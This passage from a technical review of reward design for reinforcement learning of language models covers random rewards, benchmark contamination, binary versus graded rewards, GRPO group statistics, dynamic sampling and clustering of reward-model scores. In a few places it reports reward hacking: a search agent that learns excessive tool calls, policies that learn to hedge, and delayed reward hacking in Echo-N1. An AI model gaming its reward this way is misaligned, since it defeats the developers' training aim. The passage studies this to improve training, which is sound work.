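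The effect of random rewards depends on something about the model being trained, as well as on how many wrong answers are rewarded by accident. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded was identical, but the results differed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that the training prompts matter as well. In its small-scale experiments, random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the policy more random and destroyed its abilities.

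Another possible explanation for Qwen's gains is that its training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. However, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence against pure memorization.

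These explanations are compatible, and the experiments differ in too many ways to separate them. Leaked questions could also explain why the gains are much larger on old benchmarks than on AIME 2025. In any case, a Qwen model's improvement on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that the reward contained useful information. This affects most of the research in the area. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

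### Drawing out old abilities and teaching new ones

Training can raise a policy's score by making it use its existing abilities more consistently or by giving it new ones. Inaccurate rewards seem able to make a policy considerably more consistent. Pass@k, the share of questions a policy gets right at least once in $k$ attempts, provides evidence of which kind of improvement has occurred. A policy that has only become more consistent should improve at $k = 1$ but gain little when $k$ is large.

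Zhu and Kang found that after training on wrong labels, their policy beat the untrained model with one attempt but fell behind by up to 6.1 points with more attempts. Training on clean labels gave the best results at every $k$. Shao and colleagues saw another sign of real learning with ground truth rewards. The share of answers with code rose at first, then fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language. With the uninformative rewards, that share stayed high.

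Even an accurate reward has trouble teaching something the policy never attempts. In the equation from *Rate or Fate?*, nothing changes when $b = 1$, because the policy never produces a right answer for training to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* argues that this limit is not absolute. In its experiments, policies learned behaviours that the starting model almost never showed, provided the reward was accurate and gave frequent enough feedback along the way.

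Rahman and colleagues tried supplying the missing ability before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions. When 70% of the labels in reinforcement learning were wrong, this version improved clearly, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama did not improve at all. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions without the extra mathematical text did not improve meaningfully with the same share of wrong labels.

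## How finely a reward needs to be graded

A pass-or-fail reward has only two levels, yet it can train a policy well in mathematics and code. Reward models give much finer scores. Whether the extra levels help depends on how often the scores rank answers correctly and how much they differ across the answers the policy writes.

A score can have many levels without being accurate or giving different answers different scores. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 and gives every answer 85 has 101 levels and no variance. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, combining that score with a pass-or-fail test ranks the answers just as the test alone would. A fair coin toss has only two levels and the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1, but it ranks pairs no better than chance. Longer scales don't make judges more accurate either.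 In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), language models agreed with people most closely on a scale of 0 to 5 and least closely on a scale of 0 to 10.

### The arithmetic of pass or fail

If a policy passes with probability $p$ on a prompt, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when the policy succeeds half the time. In GRPO, a group whose answers all get the same reward provides no learning signal. For a group of $G$ answers, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

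| Chance of success | Reward variance | Groups of eight with identical rewards | Average number of samples to get both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 85% | 50 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 43% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 10% | 4.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.8% | 3 |

The last column uses the formula $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). The figures are the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so a prompt that the policy nearly always gets right wastes as many groups as one it nearly always gets wrong.

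Suppose the task is to write a program, and a finer score gives credit for each test the program passes. At $p = 0.02$, eight failed programs will often have different scores, so many of the 85% of groups that produced no update with pass/fail scoring now produce one. At $p = 0.5$, almost every group already produces an update, and the finer score only changes how that update divides credit among the passing answers and among the failing ones.

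An idealized case shows how much information a pass-or-fail reward discards. If the true quality of the policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a share $p$ of them pass, the squared correlation between the reward and true quality is $3p(1-p)$. The reward therefore captures 75% of the variance in quality at $p = 0.5$ but only 6% at $p = 0.02$. A reward with $k$ levels that each hold an equal share of the answers captures $1 - 1/k^2$ of the variance, which is 94% for four levels and 98% for eight. A few levels are nearly as good as a continuous score, provided the policy's answers fall into all of them.

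### Experiments that change the grading

When policies already succeed fairly often, extra reward levels seem to make little difference. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RLOO to find items on a computer screen. With rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels, its average scores were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a model of the same size to answer questions, and replaced a reward for exactly matching the reference answer with one based on word overlap. The average over five benchmarks was 48.0 with exact matching and 48.2 with overlap. Scores with overlap were 1.2 and 1.8 points higher on two benchmarks, so they must have been about 2 points lower in total on the other three.

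Partial credit did slightly worse than all-or-nothing reward in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call software tools. With all-or-nothing reward, the model scored 80.4 on one of the two test sets. Giving 0.2 for the right format lowered this to 79.6, and giving another 0.2 for naming the right function lowered it to 76.6.

Finer rewards help most when full success is very rare, as with the puzzles in an invented programming language. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to repair software and compared its changes with the developers' own. A reward for an exact match still averaged close to zero when training ended. A reward for textual similarity, graded from 0 to 1, rose faster and produced a model that was better at repairs.

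A pass mark can also be too easy. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models drew boxes around objects in photographs and were scored on the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one. When a 50% overlap counted as success, models trained on pass-or-fail rewards succeeded about 78% of the time, as did one trained on the exact overlap. They fell behind when judged by standards stricter than their own pass mark, and taking more samples did not help. The pass-or-fail models also used a somewhat different training objective, so the pass mark may not account for the whole gap.

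Partial credit can also reinforce the wrong behavior. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward for word overlap gave varied scores within groups. But the reward didn't depend on how much the agent searched or whether the sources supported its answer. The agent learned to make excessive tool calls, and training collapsed.

### Coarse and fine judges

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied only the form of a judge's verdicts. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria for the question and gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion. The researchers used judges with 3 or 20 billion parameters to train two small Qwen policies with GRPO on medical and science questions. A stronger model then graded the trained policies.

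Ratings produced a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, but chance alone would produce a result at least this good 23% of the time. With the larger judge, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of about 1 point out of 100. Ratings reduced the number of tied answers with both judges but made the larger judge less accurate on individual criteria in all four settings. So with that judge, finer but less accurate verdicts usually trained the better policy. The true-or-false version was not very coarse, though, since ten equally weighted criteria allow 11 different totals.

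Other details of the judging mattered at least as much. Having the judge give its verdict before explaining it produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons of three formats, though it didn't consistently reduce ties. Checking all the criteria in a single call caused more groups with identical rewards, usually lowered accuracy, and produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

Lengthening the scale further may not help. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a five-point scale gave a score of 0.263 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, and a seven-point scale gave 0.254. The method averages the grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each, so even the five-point scale can produce scores between whole grades.

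A checklist gives answers more varied scores than a single overall grade does. If a judge gives 80% of answers a 4 out of 5, at least 17% of groups of eight will have identical grades. With ten independent criteria that each answer meets 80% of the time, only about one group in 10,000 will have identical total scores. Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be higher. Replacing an overall grade with a checklist can change more than the number of possible scores, because the checklist can show the judge what to look for. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, the model that writes the checklist is given an ideal answer.

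Small differences between checklist scores may also mean little. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), 94.2% of 770 attempts earned some checklist credit, many more than passed the final test. But the checklist scores correlated with the pass rate at only 0.36 and also varied with the model that made the attempt.

The middle grade is often the hardest to assign. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) first used three grades for each criterion: satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. Judges agreed least with each other and with human experts on "partially satisfied", so the developers merged the three grades into two for training.

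*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) gives a reason to keep the middle grade: a pass rate can hide changes in quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 1. Then 16% of answers pass. If training lowers the mean to −1 and doubles the standard deviation, 16% still pass, although the average answer is much worse. A second mark at −1 would reveal the change, because the share of answers below it rises from 16% to 50%.

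### Getting more from a coarse reward

Developers can choose prompts of medium difficulty instead of refining the reward. If $p$, the policy's chance of success on a prompt, is between 0.2 and 0.8, at most 17% of groups of eight responses will have identical rewards. But developers have to estimate $p$ by sampling, and it changes as the policy improves.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does the selection during training. Its method, called dynamic sampling, drops every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. When the researchers added it to their other changes to GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change. They added the changes in only one order, so the gain might have been different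 without the earlier ones.

Dynamic sampling did not significantly lengthen DAPO's training, because the model needed fewer steps and the slowest answers take up most of the sampling time anyway. It was less worthwhile in *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality. Under ordinary GRPO, every answer received the same reward in 15.75% of groups. Removing these groups required 1.87 times as many samples and lengthened each epoch by about 40%, while the model's correlation with the reference scores rose by less than 0.01. The developers went back to ordinary GRPO. Comparisons by training step can hide the extra sampling, because dynamic sampling may use several rounds per step, for example five, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes.

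Discarding groups also removes most of the hardest prompts from training. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead draws more samples for those prompts. If each sample is correct with probability $p = 0.02$, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does 73% of the time.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that on hard prompts dynamic sampling strengthens the push against wrong answers more than the push towards right ones, but this is true only of the average push per answer. The total pushes grow equally, because the advantages in each group add up to zero. At $p = 0.02$ with groups of eight, a wrong answer's average advantage grows about 7.6 times in size, because only 13% of wrong answers are in a mixed group to begin with, while a right answer's average advantage hardly changes. The averages differ because right answers are more common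 in the groups that remain.

Developers can also draw many answers to each prompt and train only on those whose rewards differ most. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) proves that the subset with the largest reward variance always consists of some of the highest-scoring answers and some of the lowest. With a pass-or-fail reward, this subset has equal numbers of passes and failures when there are enough of both. In a typical run, the researchers drew 64 answers per prompt and trained on 16.

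This saves time because a GPU can generate many answers in parallel, but updating the policy on all of them requires far more memory. In six experiments on mathematics and chemistry with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the method reached ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. In some of these comparisons, ordinary GRPO drew only as many answers as it trained on, so part of the gain may come from drawing more answers. But keeping the most varied answers worked better than keeping random ones or only the highest-scoring ones. Drawing more than about 128 answers made results worse for the same training time.

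Xu and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with checkable answers. A reward model's highest and lowest scores will often have the largest errors, so this method could select the answers that mislead the policy most.

### Differences between equally good answers

Reward models often don't give similar scores to equally good answers, a failure that the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests for. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a Skywork reward model to score answers to a question asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, scored −1.3, while Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Across seven of the tested answers, about 60% of the variance in scores is between answers that are equally right or equally wrong.

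In Razin and colleagues' theory, all of this counts as reward variance. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that only the variance between better and worse answers is useful, and they propose two measures in place of accuracy. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer scores higher by more than a set tolerance. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance. On the Ties subset, four public reward models had discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but specificity of 35% to 45%.

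GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies these meaningless differences along with other noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a case in which one answer scores a single step above seven tied answers, and its advantage is the same however small the step is. Random error can also give an advantage the wrong sign. A formula in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a probability of about 14% for this in a group of eight, even when the answer's true score is one standard deviation of the judge's error above average.

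In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model. It had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

Garg and colleagues also measured how often graded rewards lead GRPO to reinforce failed answers. In an early training batch, 18% of all answers were failures with a positive advantage. This can't happen with an accurate pass-or-fail reward, since no failure can score above the group average. Adjusting rewards for length causes a similar problem. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) found that one such adjustment reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages with finely graded scores, but only 0.30% after the researchers converted the same stored answers' scores to pass or fail.

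### Rounding the scores

Viswanathan and colleagues propose grouping answers whose scores are too close to distinguish and using each group's rank as the reward for every answer in it. They run the reward model four times on each answer, with a small random part of the network switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then group answers whose scores probably lie within a set distance of each other. The method adds about 15% to the running time.

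Clustering the scores of a reward model called GRM raised its specificity on Ties from 41% to 79% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. The benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one, fell from 83% to 35%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.9 on the MATH benchmark after GRPO training with the clustered scores and a weak KL penalty, compared with 39.5 after the same training with the original scores.

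The paper compares clustered and original scores for four reward models, two KL penalties and three benchmarks, with three runs each. Clustering improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and the paper reports no significant losses. But on MATH, both policies trained with GRM under the weak penalty scored below the untrained model's 47.2, so clustering only made the decline smaller. With a newer Skywork model and the stronger penalty, clustering lowered the average MATH score from 51.6 to 33.4, because in one run the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The paper doesn't count this as a significant loss because the three runs varied so much.

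A more controlled experiment tested whether clustering stops a policy from learning a minor bias. The researchers trained reward models on pairs that mostly favoured following instructions, but 10% or 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the original scores first got better at the task, then got worse as they hedged more. One policy first answered a riddle with a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar", and later with a string of qualifications. Policies trained on clustered scores hedged less and stayed good at the task. Clipping the extreme scores worked when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%.

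*Echo-N1* (2025) reports a similar benefit in training for empathetic conversation. Its reward model estimates the probability that an answer is better than a reference answer. Turning that probability into a discrete reward produced a better policy than using it directly, and reward hacking began later.
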